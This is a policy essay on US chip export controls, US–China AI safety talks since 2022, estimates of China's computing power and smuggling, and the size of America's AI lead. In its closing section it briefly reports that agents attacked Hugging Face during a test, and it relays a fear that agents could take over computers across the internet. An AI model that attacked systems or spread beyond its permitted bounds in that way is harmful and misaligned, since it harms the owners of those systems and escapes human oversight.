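Approval would be slow, because a formal treaty needs two-thirds of the US Senate, and equal rules on compute would need the agreement of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make the chips, the memory or the chipmaking machines. China might also object in principle. The Fudan University researchers who call chips a test of sincerity write that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access. They were discussing the H200 licences, but the same objection could apply to membership that Washington and its allies could withdraw.

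### A halt to further tightening

In the most modest bargain, Washington would keep all existing controls but promise not to add new ones, and Beijing would keep talking about AI safety and perhaps send more technical experts. No one has published this as a formal offer, though it goes only a little beyond Xiao Qian's request for no new restrictions just before a round of talks. It also follows from Triolo's warning about sharper denial.

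The 2025 trade truce set a partial precedent by suspending the rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies. The suspension ends a few weeks after the planned meeting in Miami, and Trump could extend it without asking Congress or any ally. He could also give data centres that serve Chinese customers more time to obtain licences under the November rule.

However, a halt would need a definition of "new". Washington could describe the November rule on remote access as closing a loophole, while the Chinese commerce ministry treated it as a breach of the leaders' consensus. A workable promise would probably freeze the list of controlled goods but leave the United States free to pursue smugglers.

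Even a promise that Washington kept would be worth less to China each year. The performance limit on chips would stay the same while Nvidia's best products improved, so the gap between what American and Chinese companies could buy would keep growing without any new rule. The United States would be making a concession in return for talks that are already taking place.

### Chips arrive at once

Any deal that eases the controls benefits Chinese companies immediately. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) calculates that the H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's best chip, and reports that Chinese companies have ordered more than 2 million H200s. China could begin using them within weeks of delivery, but it would take much longer to see whether China was keeping a promise to test models properly.

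Chips also last for years, so a later ban does not undo an earlier sale. DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips it imported before the 2023 limits took effect. McGuire told Mallaby he estimated that a decision to stop selling would take a few years to have its effect. O'Keefe sees the same danger in his own plan, since a country could join, collect its share of chips and model weights, and leave.

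One answer is to sell in stages. Phillips-Robins and Tan would sell only chips about as good as those China already makes in quantity, and would limit the number so that the United States kept roughly eight or nine times as much compute. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, would stop sales whenever the American advantage fell below ten to one. Neither plan concerns safety, but Washington could use the same licences to release each batch of chips only after China had met an agreed condition. This would be easier to administer than a ratio, because Washington can count its own deliveries but has to estimate how many chips China makes. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 ranged from 200,000 to 800,000. A staged sale would still work only if both governments expected the next stage to happen.

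Washington could also offer rented compute, which it can cut off. McGuire conceded that if Chinese developers did all their work on American clouds, the ability to "shut that all off" would give the United States more control. Mallaby doubted that anyone could cut off access without knowing which accounts belonged to Chinese companies. The November rule on remote access partly solves this problem for large data centres, but smaller customers can still go undetected. A developer that lost access would keep any model it had already trained and copied to its own machines.

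An offer of chips is worth less to Beijing the more easily Washington can cut off the supply. The Fudan researchers doubt that China would build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supplies it considers unstable or uncontrollable. Graylin thinks Beijing declined the H200 because it cares more about technological independence than about gaining a few months. If he is right, Chinese leaders would prefer chipmaking machines to chips, and the United States could hardly take the machines back.

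### Military use

In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) considers looser chip rules the most worrying part of Trump's technology policy and thinks the administration may be sacrificing long-term advantage for short-term stability. Mallaby accepts that China may use powerful models against the United States, but would handle that danger as the superpowers handled nuclear weapons, through deterrence and perhaps some limits on each side's arsenal.

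Triolo replies that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have few or no military links. American officials disagree, and one told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek was helping the Chinese military. Triolo is more convincing on rented compute, where he argues that no government would let its armed forces send sensitive data to data centres abroad. That would keep the Chinese military from running its systems on rented chips, but the military could still use a model at home that a company had trained on them.

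### Paying for safety

Critics also fear that if China received chips for closing one model, it would have a reason to hold back the next safety measure until Washington offered more. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that some critics already think Beijing uses engagement as cover for complaints about export controls. The Thorbecke column, which Jewish World Review reprinted, argues that "Existential risks can't become bargaining chips."

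Washington is poorly placed to insist on that principle after trading chip licences for a share of the revenue. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Fortune that the 2025 arrangement showed that political whim, rather than careful thought about Chinese military power, decides what the United States bans. Bresnick attributes the wider loosening of US controls to alarm over China's controls on rare earths, so Beijing has already seen that pressure can produce concessions. Advocates of a trade can fairly say that a safety measure would be a better return than money or minerals.

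The United States would still have to avoid trading chips for restrictions that China would impose anyway. The head of one Chinese AI company told Mallaby they were unsure how much longer the company could keep publishing its models' weights, and he thinks Beijing will quite likely restrict models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos to protect its own networks. He worries that China might restrict them at home while letting companies release the weights abroad. That would be hard to sustain, because weights that anyone can download would soon reach criminals in China too. If Beijing reached that conclusion on its own, the United States would not need to offer chips in exchange for the restriction.

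## What the talks since 2022 show about the effect of the controls

Chinese critics of the controls, and Americans such as Mallaby who would trade them away, believe that the controls have already damaged cooperation on AI. We can roughly check this by comparing the dates of the rules and the meetings. If tightening the controls makes China less willing to cooperate, official contact should stop or worsen after a new rule and recover after Washington relaxes one.

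| Date | Chip controls | Talks and other channels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2022 | | China cancels or suspends eight channels after Pelosi visits Taiwan |
| 7 October 2022 | First broad controls | |
| 14 November 2022 | | Bali: Biden and Xi agree to resume climate talks |
| 17 October 2023 | Tighter limits on chips | |
| 6 November 2023 | | Washington: first nuclear arms-control consultation in years |
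| 15 November 2023 | | California: Biden and Xi agree to hold AI talks and restore military contacts |
| 14 May 2024 | | Geneva: first official AI talks |
| 17 July 2024 | | China suspends arms-control consultations over arms sales to Taiwan |
| 16 November 2024 | | Lima: statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
| 2 December 2024 | Controls on chipmaking equipment and memory | |
| April to August 2025 | H20 sales stopped, then allowed | Trade talks only |
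| 15 January 2026 | H200 rule loosened | |
| Mid-May 2026 | | Beijing: agreement to start an AI dialogue |
| 31 May 2026 | Guidance on Chinese subsidiaries abroad | |
| 20 September 2026 | | New York: US proposes incident alerts |
| 25 September 2026 | | Washington: incident channel agreed |
| 16 November 2026 | Remote access rule | |
| 19 November 2026 | Remote access rule takes effect | Shenzhen: understanding on military AI |

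Washington introduced four large sets of restrictions in this period. The presidents met within six weeks after each of the first two, and reopened or created communication channels. They met within three days after the latest. Only the December 2024 package was followed by a long silence on AI. Relaxing the rules did not obviously help either. Trump let H20 sales resume in the summer of 2025, but the two governments did not agree to discuss AI safety again until nine months later.

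This pattern is partly due to the calendar. The G20 and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum bring the two presidents together most autumns, and the Commerce Department has issued its biggest packages between October and December. A summit soon after a new rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule did no harm. The results of each meeting are more informative.

### Geneva, 14 May 2024

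Biden and Xi agreed in California to hold the Geneva talks, 29 days after the second set of chip controls. A week before the talks, the Commerce Department revoked licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei, but China still sent its delegation. On the day of the talks, Biden announced that the tariff on Chinese semiconductors would double to 50%.

The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. Tarun Chhabra, one of its two leaders, later testified for Anthropic in favour of the controls. According to the Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's side, with support from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator. Americans complained that China sent diplomats. Diplomats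 did lead its side, but the agencies that write China's AI rules also took part.

The day after the talks, each government publicised a grievance (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*). The White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The Chinese foreign ministry said it had taken "a stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure. Both governments called the talks constructive and agreed that AI carried risks, but they issued no joint statement and announced no project or date for further talks.

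American accounts of the talks became harsher over time. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author has attended unofficial US–China meetings on AI, reports private complaints that the Chinese delegation did not seriously engage with the risks of frontier models. McGuire gives a similar account. The most damaging claim is that Chinese officials would not discuss AI safety at all until Washington lifted the chip controls. That is harder to reconcile with the statements of May 2024, in which the White House described an exchange on each country's approach to AI safety. Those statements are not conclusive, since diplomats can write polite summaries of bad meetings.

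The Geneva meeting is nonetheless the clearest case of the controls hindering talks. Chinese officials used part of it, the only official AI meeting of the Biden years, to protest against the controls. It is less clear how much other discussion the protest displaced. Geopolitechs suggests that Beijing saw the dialogue mainly as a way to stabilize the overall relationship, as it had once seen climate talks. A delegation with that aim might have been just as vague about rogue AI without a complaint about chips.

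China remained open to talks afterwards. When Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing in August 2024, China announced that the two governments would hold a second round at a suitable time, but they never did.

### Lima, and two years without talks

The next result came at the APEC summit in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi, in the White House's words, "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese summary of the meeting made the same point. This agreement between the two accounts did not recur in Shenzhen two years later.

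In May 2024 an American official publicly invited China and Russia to match a promise by the United States, Britain and France to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China took more than six months to do so, although it presumably never intended to let software launch its missiles. A government can be slow to make even a commitment that requires no change in its plans if it suspects the other side's reasons for asking.

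Sixteen days after the Lima meeting, the Commerce Department issued its December package of export controls. China responded the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons, and within a week it opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia. It did not renounce the Lima statement or cancel the second round of AI talks. The Biden administration had only seven weeks left, so the new controls can hardly have disrupted much cooperation with it.

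The change of administration seems a better explanation for the longer silence than the chip controls, though American interest in talks had already declined before Trump returned. In November 2024 the Biden administration gathered government AI safety institutes in San Francisco without inviting China. In February 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris, the United States refused to sign a declaration that China signed, and Vice President JD Vance told the audience he had not come to talk about AI safety. Given that attitude, the Trump administration was unlikely to seek safety talks with Beijing whatever it did about chips.

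The two governments also kept meeting. Their trade negotiators held five rounds of talks between May and October 2025, in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur. Geopolitechs describes the Trump administration as cold towards an AI dialogue in this period and says negotiations over AI concentrated on chip controls and computing power. The controls may have hindered cooperation by taking up the attention of officials who might otherwise have discussed safety. But the same officials also discussed soybeans and TikTok, so the administration's lack of interest in an AI dialogue probably mattered more.

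### Beijing and New York, 2026

Washington's interest returned in April 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws well enough to alarm governments. Singapore's cybersecurity agency wrote to every operator of critical infrastructure, asking its board to reassess the threat. On 24 April a US Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda for Trump's visit to Beijing. Geopolitechs suggests this was probably because of Mythos and because American officials thought Chinese developers would soon have similar models. If Washington made its own companies test such models before release and Beijing did not, criminals could get the same abilities from China, and only American firms would have slowed down.

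On this account, the change was mostly in Washington. The January H200 rule might also have helped by easing relations, but there is little sign that it did. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) that chip controls were "notably absent" from the Beijing summit. It attributes this partly to China's growing confidence that it can supply its own chips, which made relief from the controls less urgent. If China cares less about buying American chips, it also has less reason to make AI talks conditional on access to them.

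The two governments described the result differently. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry said that the presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had not yet made a formal announcement, so China announced the talks first, although it supposedly fears safety talks as a trap. Trump told Fox News that guardrails "could be" possible, but that it was "a little hard" to propose them to a competitor. Bessent was more definite, promising a protocol to keep models away from non-state actors. Lim and Kok (2026) wrote in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two sides discussed a dialogue in May but did not formalise it.

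Relations over technology did not improve during the summer. Two weeks after the Beijing summit, the Commerce Department issued its guidance on Chinese subsidiaries abroad. On 8 September the National Security Agency and two other agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. Twelve days later He Lifeng and his trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York.

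Bessent proposed at the talks that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines, the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. Li called the talks "not bad". China's first account of the talks listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the American proposal. As of 21 September, Beijing had not said whether it would accept the proposal.

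Greer's remark is the best single piece of evidence that China will discuss AI safety without getting anything on chips. It is an American official's description of the agenda, but a Chinese account gives it some support. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman listed the subjects of the round as tariffs, new councils on trade and investment, an extension of the trade truce, and AI. He did not mention chips. He also called it the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". It could be a first two years after the Geneva talks because the foreign ministry had run those, and economic officials now handled the subject.

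The tone of official summaries doesn't help much in judging any of these meetings. China Daily described the exchanges at the New York talks as "candid, in-depth and constructive". China had used nearly the same words about the Geneva meeting, which left many on the American side dissatisfied, according to Geopolitechs.

### The incident channel

Beijing accepted the idea within five days. The White House announced the channel on 25 September, as Xi ended his state visit, and the Chinese government confirmed it the next day. According to the American text, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the countries had "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue, would hold the next exchange "by November 2026" and would set up a channel for "SI incidents". According to the Chinese text, reported in the same article, they had agreed on establishing an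 AI dialogue, would meet "in November 2026" and would set up a channel for "AI incidents". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also put the next round in November.

The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Beijing kept using "AI" in its own statement. The difference is minor in itself, but it shows that the two governments published separate announcements rather than a common text, and that their accounts could differ even on terminology. The two governments will find it much harder to agree on what counts as an "incident".

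Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each government would have to tell the other. In ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), the Associated Press called the Chinese statement "light on details". Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that a working system would need named contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, noted that the arrangement leaves out private companies. This is a serious gap because the engineers running a model would probably be the first to know it had escaped, and in both countries most of them work for companies.

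For comparison, the American and Soviet governments signed a memorandum to set up their hotline on 20 June 1963, with an annex that specified the equipment, including a telegraph circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki and a backup radio link through Tangier. The line was working 71 days later. By 5 December 2026, 71 days after the White House announced the AI channel, there was still no public sign of a working line. The governments may have settled the details privately, but on 10 November Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, The Straits Times reported.

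The chip controls probably don't explain the vagueness. The US had proposed the channel in general terms, and five days was too short to negotiate details before a summit that both presidents wanted to look successful. China also agreed at the summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces, and it published no more detail about that than about AI.

China sounded willing to continue exchanges afterwards, and Xinhua gave the official position on 29 September in the headline *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

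### Shenzhen, and the missing November round

The rule on remote access, issued on 16 November, took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The timing made the summit a strong test of whether a new restriction spoils a meeting. Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, listed the controls alongside the trade truce and Iran as issues for the summit. The meeting went ahead and lasted about an hour, and the two men were visibly friendly. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that Xi had gone to the airport to greet Trump, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power.

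Bessent announced the main AI result the next day on CNBC. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that it should not be autonomous in major military actions. A moment later he said more narrowly that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Only the broader version would cover a drone choosing a single target.

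The Chinese account is even less detailed. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The readout does not mention military decisions. Xi may well have accepted Bessent's wording in the meeting, and the readout does not contradict it, but China has not publicly committed itself as it did in Lima. Nine days later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

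The readout does not mention chips either. Xi asked for more communication on trade and for each side to address the other's concerns, which may include chips. He was more direct about Taiwan, asking the United States to "do the right thing" and avoid major disruptions to the relationship. He seems to have reserved his warning for Taiwan because China has broken off talks over it before.

China had announced a round of AI talks for November, but no public account of a meeting separate from the Shenzhen summit had appeared by 5 December. The two governments may have decided to count the presidents' conversation at the summit as the round. Bessent had said on 10 November that the summit would "advance" the dialogue, and the American phrase "by November" allows this reading more easily than the Chinese wording does. Alternatively, technical officials may have met without publicity, or the round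 may have been delayed.

If the meeting slipped, the rule of 16 November is an obvious possible cause, and this would be the first AI meeting since 2022 that a new control had plausibly disrupted. But the summit, the tariff negotiations and disorganisation are also possible causes. In its published complaints about the rule, China threatened countermeasures but did not link them to the AI dialogue. The main business of such a round would have been an exchange of testing methods, the item Bessent promised most often, and neither government has reported one.

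As of early December, the next opportunity is the Miami meeting, but the tariff cuts and the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, will probably take up most of it.

### What has made China break off talks

China is known to punish the United States by cutting off official talks and cooperation. Pelosi landed in Taiwan on 2 August 2022, and three days later the Chinese foreign ministry announced eight measures. It cancelled a planned call between military commanders, the annual defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea. It suspended cooperation on returning illegal migrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime, drugs and climate change. Climate talks resumed after three months and the military channels after fifteen.

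The first broad chip controls followed two months later. They did far more economic damage than Pelosi's visit, but China published no such list. It complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022. In 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips made by the American company Micron, and it required licences for exports of gallium and germanium. Three days after the October 2023 controls, it announced restrictions on graphite. Two and a half weeks after that, its officials were in Washington for the arms-control consultation.

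That consultation is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. It began right after the United States imposed one set of chip controls and continued despite them. China suspended it in July 2024, a month after the United States approved the sale of $360 million of drones and missiles to Taiwan, and cited the arms sales as the reason. China did not suspend the AI dialogue, and in August it agreed to a second round.

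Beijing has usually responded to chip controls with economic measures and to US moves on Taiwan by closing channels of communication. This makes sense if Chinese leaders want retaliation to resemble the offence. A ban on mineral exports hurts the industries that lobby Washington about trade, while cancelling a meeting makes a political point about sovereignty.

One episode was an exception to this pattern, or nearly one. On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to companies owned by listed Chinese firms. China responded on 9 October with broad controls on rare earths, and the next day Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff and wrote that there seemed to be no reason to meet Xi as planned. They did meet, in South Korea on 30 October, after both sides had agreed to suspend their new rules. The US export control had nearly prevented the summit, and Washington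 backed down to save it. No AI dialogue was under way at the time, but if one had been, it would surely have been at risk.

### How much the record can prove

The October 2025 episode also shows that the table can mislead, because officials in Washington sometimes hold back restrictions they know would endanger a summit. Press reports in July 2025 described orders to the Commerce Department to avoid tough moves against China during trade talks, and Trump's remark about Megaspeed suggested similar caution in 2026. The published controls may therefore be the ones officials expected Beijing to tolerate, and a harsher rule might not be as harmless to the talks.

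The talks also can't be compared with an earlier period, because every official conversation between the two countries about modern AI has taken place under the controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the first broad controls. The best evidence that the controls hurt cooperation is Gewirtz's recollection that Beijing at first responded coldly to the Biden administration's proposal, partly out of anger over chips. This suggests that the controls delayed talks. Without the controls, the Geneva talks might have happened a year earlier, though whether they would have gone better is a guess.

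China's dealings with a friendlier government give some idea of the controls' effect. On 6 May 2024, eight days before the US–China talks in Geneva, Xi and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, issued a joint declaration on AI governance in Paris. France was not trying to stop China from building frontier models. The Geneva talks produced no common text, so better relations did make a difference. But the French declaration too consisted mostly of general principles, and it created no shared tests and no obligation to report accidents. Chinese diplomacy on AI tends towards broad statements even when chips are not in dispute.

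The American and British governments trust each other enough to test AI models together. Their AI safety institutes agreed to do so on 1 April 2024, and by November they had published joint results on one of Anthropic's models. Similar cooperation between Washington and Beijing would be unlikely even without the chip controls, given Taiwan, espionage and two decades of military rivalry. The controls are part of that rivalry, and their effect on cooperation probably can't be separated from the effects of the rest of it.

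The talks since 2022 give some confidence that tightening the controls does not by itself stop the two governments from talking or reaching modest agreements. The evidence is best for 2026, when China accepted an incident channel while chips were off the agenda and went through with a summit on the day a new control took effect. A fair estimate of the damage would be a year's delay before the Geneva meeting, some wasted hours in it, and possibly the November round that did not take place.

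The agreements reached so far are a poor guide to how the controls would affect more demanding ones. A statement about nuclear launches, a promise to set up a warning line and an undefined understanding about military AI would not delay a model, open a laboratory to outsiders or lose a company a customer. China could accept each of them while resenting the controls as much as ever. The two governments have not yet tried to negotiate a commitment demanding enough for Beijing to ask for chips in return, so the record contains no case in which the controls could have decided the outcome.

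## Whether the controls widen the American lead and whether a lead makes AI safer

The case for pressure also depends on two beliefs, that chip controls lengthen the American lead and that a longer lead lets American developers be more careful. People can check both without waiting for a demanding negotiation.

### Three months or eight

McGuire's May 2026 estimate of eight months is a judgement about the two countries as a whole, and he gives no calculation for it. Most other estimates compare open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, with closed American models that customers can use only over the internet.

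Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high as the best open-weight model on an index designed for comparing models over time. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and an Anthropic model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so a single reading depends heavily on its date.

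The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

Government testers have focused most on hacking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2, the open model that Hugging Face's investigators ran in July. CAISI (2026) found it about level overall with an OpenAI model released six months earlier, and about level in hacking with an Anthropic model released four months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model and one from DeepSeek. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*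 reports a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. The American research group Epoch AI tracks both general ability and hacking, and publishes its results in *Open-weight models*.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, May 2026 | The two countries overall | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months |
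| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 3 months |

These figures could overstate or understate the gap. A Chinese company may have a better model that it has not published, which would make the true gap smaller. American companies certainly hold models back, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and Raschka notes that they may have reached a given score in private well before the public date. Unreleased models matter most to a company deciding whether it can wait, while a hospital worried about criminals should care more about the weights anyone can download. Whichever models are compared, nobody has measured a gap close to the 18 months that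 McGuire thinks tighter controls could produce.

### China's share of the world's computing power

Researchers count computing power in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic. The H100 came before the H200 and matches it on this measure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every route by which Chinese companies obtain computing power:

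| Route | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Renting abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents is about 14% of the roughly 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. A companion article worked from what Chinese models need for training and everyday use, and arrived at about the same total. The agreement is encouraging, though ChinaTalk claims only to be right within a factor of ten.

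Other estimates are lower mainly because they leave things out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, a falling share, but it excludes smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, estimates that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China, counting chips made there, and 72% in the United States.

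On that last estimate, the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. If China's stock doubled every year, China would need almost three years to reach the present American level, yet its models trail by months. Chinese developers must be making up much of the difference, whether by using chips more efficiently, by copying, or by devoting more of their chips to training and fewer to serving customers.

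### Ways around the controls

Smuggled chips may supply about a third of China's computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a likely range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It uses two methods. The first, based on court cases and press reports about chips leaving legitimate supply chains, gave about 530,000. The second, based on estimates of how many dealers sell banned chips inside China and how many each one sells, gave about 700,000.

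The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. The researchers assume that about a quarter is detected, partly by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The cases they found range from a college student with six chips to employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom American prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment through a front company. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

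Even small buyers can get restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit networks, identified at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought within larger contracts between July 2025 and January 2026. The controls still have some effect despite smuggling, because dealers can charge one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price and buyers cannot get help from Nvidia when a cluster breaks down.

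Cloud rental is probably the largest leak in the controls and certainly the least understood. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is everything available to rent worldwide minus what the American frontier laboratories use. The lower figure rests on reported deals, and she thinks it is closer to the truth.

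Chinese rules against sending users' data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle to training large models on chips rented overseas than the delay in sending data over long distances. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can do such training because of the delay, but this is unconvincing because the heavy data traffic during training is between chips in the same building. The November rule on remote access should limit such rentals.

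Chinese-made chips have replaced some of the chips Nvidia can no longer sell in China. Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of new computing power in China, measured by advertised chip speeds and excluding smuggled chips. Chip counts overstate the strength of the domestic industry, since the 600,000 Huawei 910B chips in ChinaTalk's tally can do only about as much arithmetic as 202,000 H100s. Arithmetic speed also overstates the chips' usefulness, because a processor spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, as Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains.

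Scale is the greater problem. Huawei produces a tiny fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does, and Epoch AI thinks that fraction could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, gets around the controls because the new model benefits from computing power that an American company paid for, without any chips being exported. The Fudan University researchers noted that a White House memorandum issued before the Beijing summit alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" of distillation, mostly from China.

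The evidence about particular models is weaker. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of two American models. They did not prove it, and the model's developer, Z.ai, did not comment. Distillation can shorten a lead but is unlikely to reverse one, because the copier needs a stronger model to copy. It also works only on models that outsiders can use, so an American company keeps its full advantage in a model it does not release.

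### How much of the lead comes from the controls

McGuire writes that Chinese companies and officials have repeatedly called the controls the biggest constraint on their AI development. These statements are good evidence that the controls hurt, but weaker evidence of how much, because companies that are behind have reason to blame something outside their control, and officials who want the controls lifted have reason to stress the harm.

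Money is another likely cause. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. A Stanford University report that the Fudan researchers cite puts American private investment in AI at about 23 times China's. Chinese companies would therefore buy fewer chips than their American rivals even without the controls.

Skill matters as well, since plentiful chips do not guarantee a leading model. The best American open-weight model in early December was Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka puts 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon faces no export controls and runs one of the largest cloud businesses in the world, though it may have put more effort into other products.

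Chinese developers have also improved their models without training new ones from scratch. Z.ai said that every gain in GLM-5.3, its August model, came from post-training, the further training that teaches a finished base model to reason, write code or use tools. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it used the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai thus had the strongest open-weight model for hacking on Epoch AI's index two months after releasing GLM-5.2. Post-training uses chips too, but a developer can make this sort of progress with a cluster it already has.

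A before-and-after comparison gives no clear answer. Epoch AI put the average gap in general ability at about three months in October 2025 and four months since January 2026, after Washington had stopped H20 sales and then allowed them again. Supporters of the controls would expect the gap to widen, but AISI found the gap in hacking shrinking over roughly the same period. Because old chips keep working, any effect of the controls may also come late.

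Comparing Chinese developers that lose a source of chips with similar ones that do not would provide better evidence. The November rule may allow this comparison, because some developers, such as ByteDance, rely on large clusters in Southeast Asia while others do more of their training in China. If the companies that lose rented chips fall behind the others during 2027, the controls will be the most likely reason. If they all keep pace, an 18-month lead will look unattainable.

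Outsiders can make that comparison only if they know how many chips each company uses. The four large American cloud providers declined to tell ChinaTalk what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies. ChinaTalk wants a rule requiring cloud providers to identify their customers, which would help officials judge the controls as well as enforce them.

The controls probably account for some of the present lead, because they make chips scarcer, more expensive and less reliable in China. The forecast that closing the loopholes would more than double the lead may prove right if the best models keep needing more computing power. But the experience of 2026 doesn't support it, because Chinese developers stayed within months of the frontier with a small fraction of America's chips.

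### What a lead could buy

A company that is ahead can delay a model without losing its place, and Amodei has made the most specific proposal for using such a delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that he changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of the next AI and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet. He thinks spending an extra year or two studying current models could greatly reduce the danger.

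In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Under the speed limit, a company with a much stronger new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to help build later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

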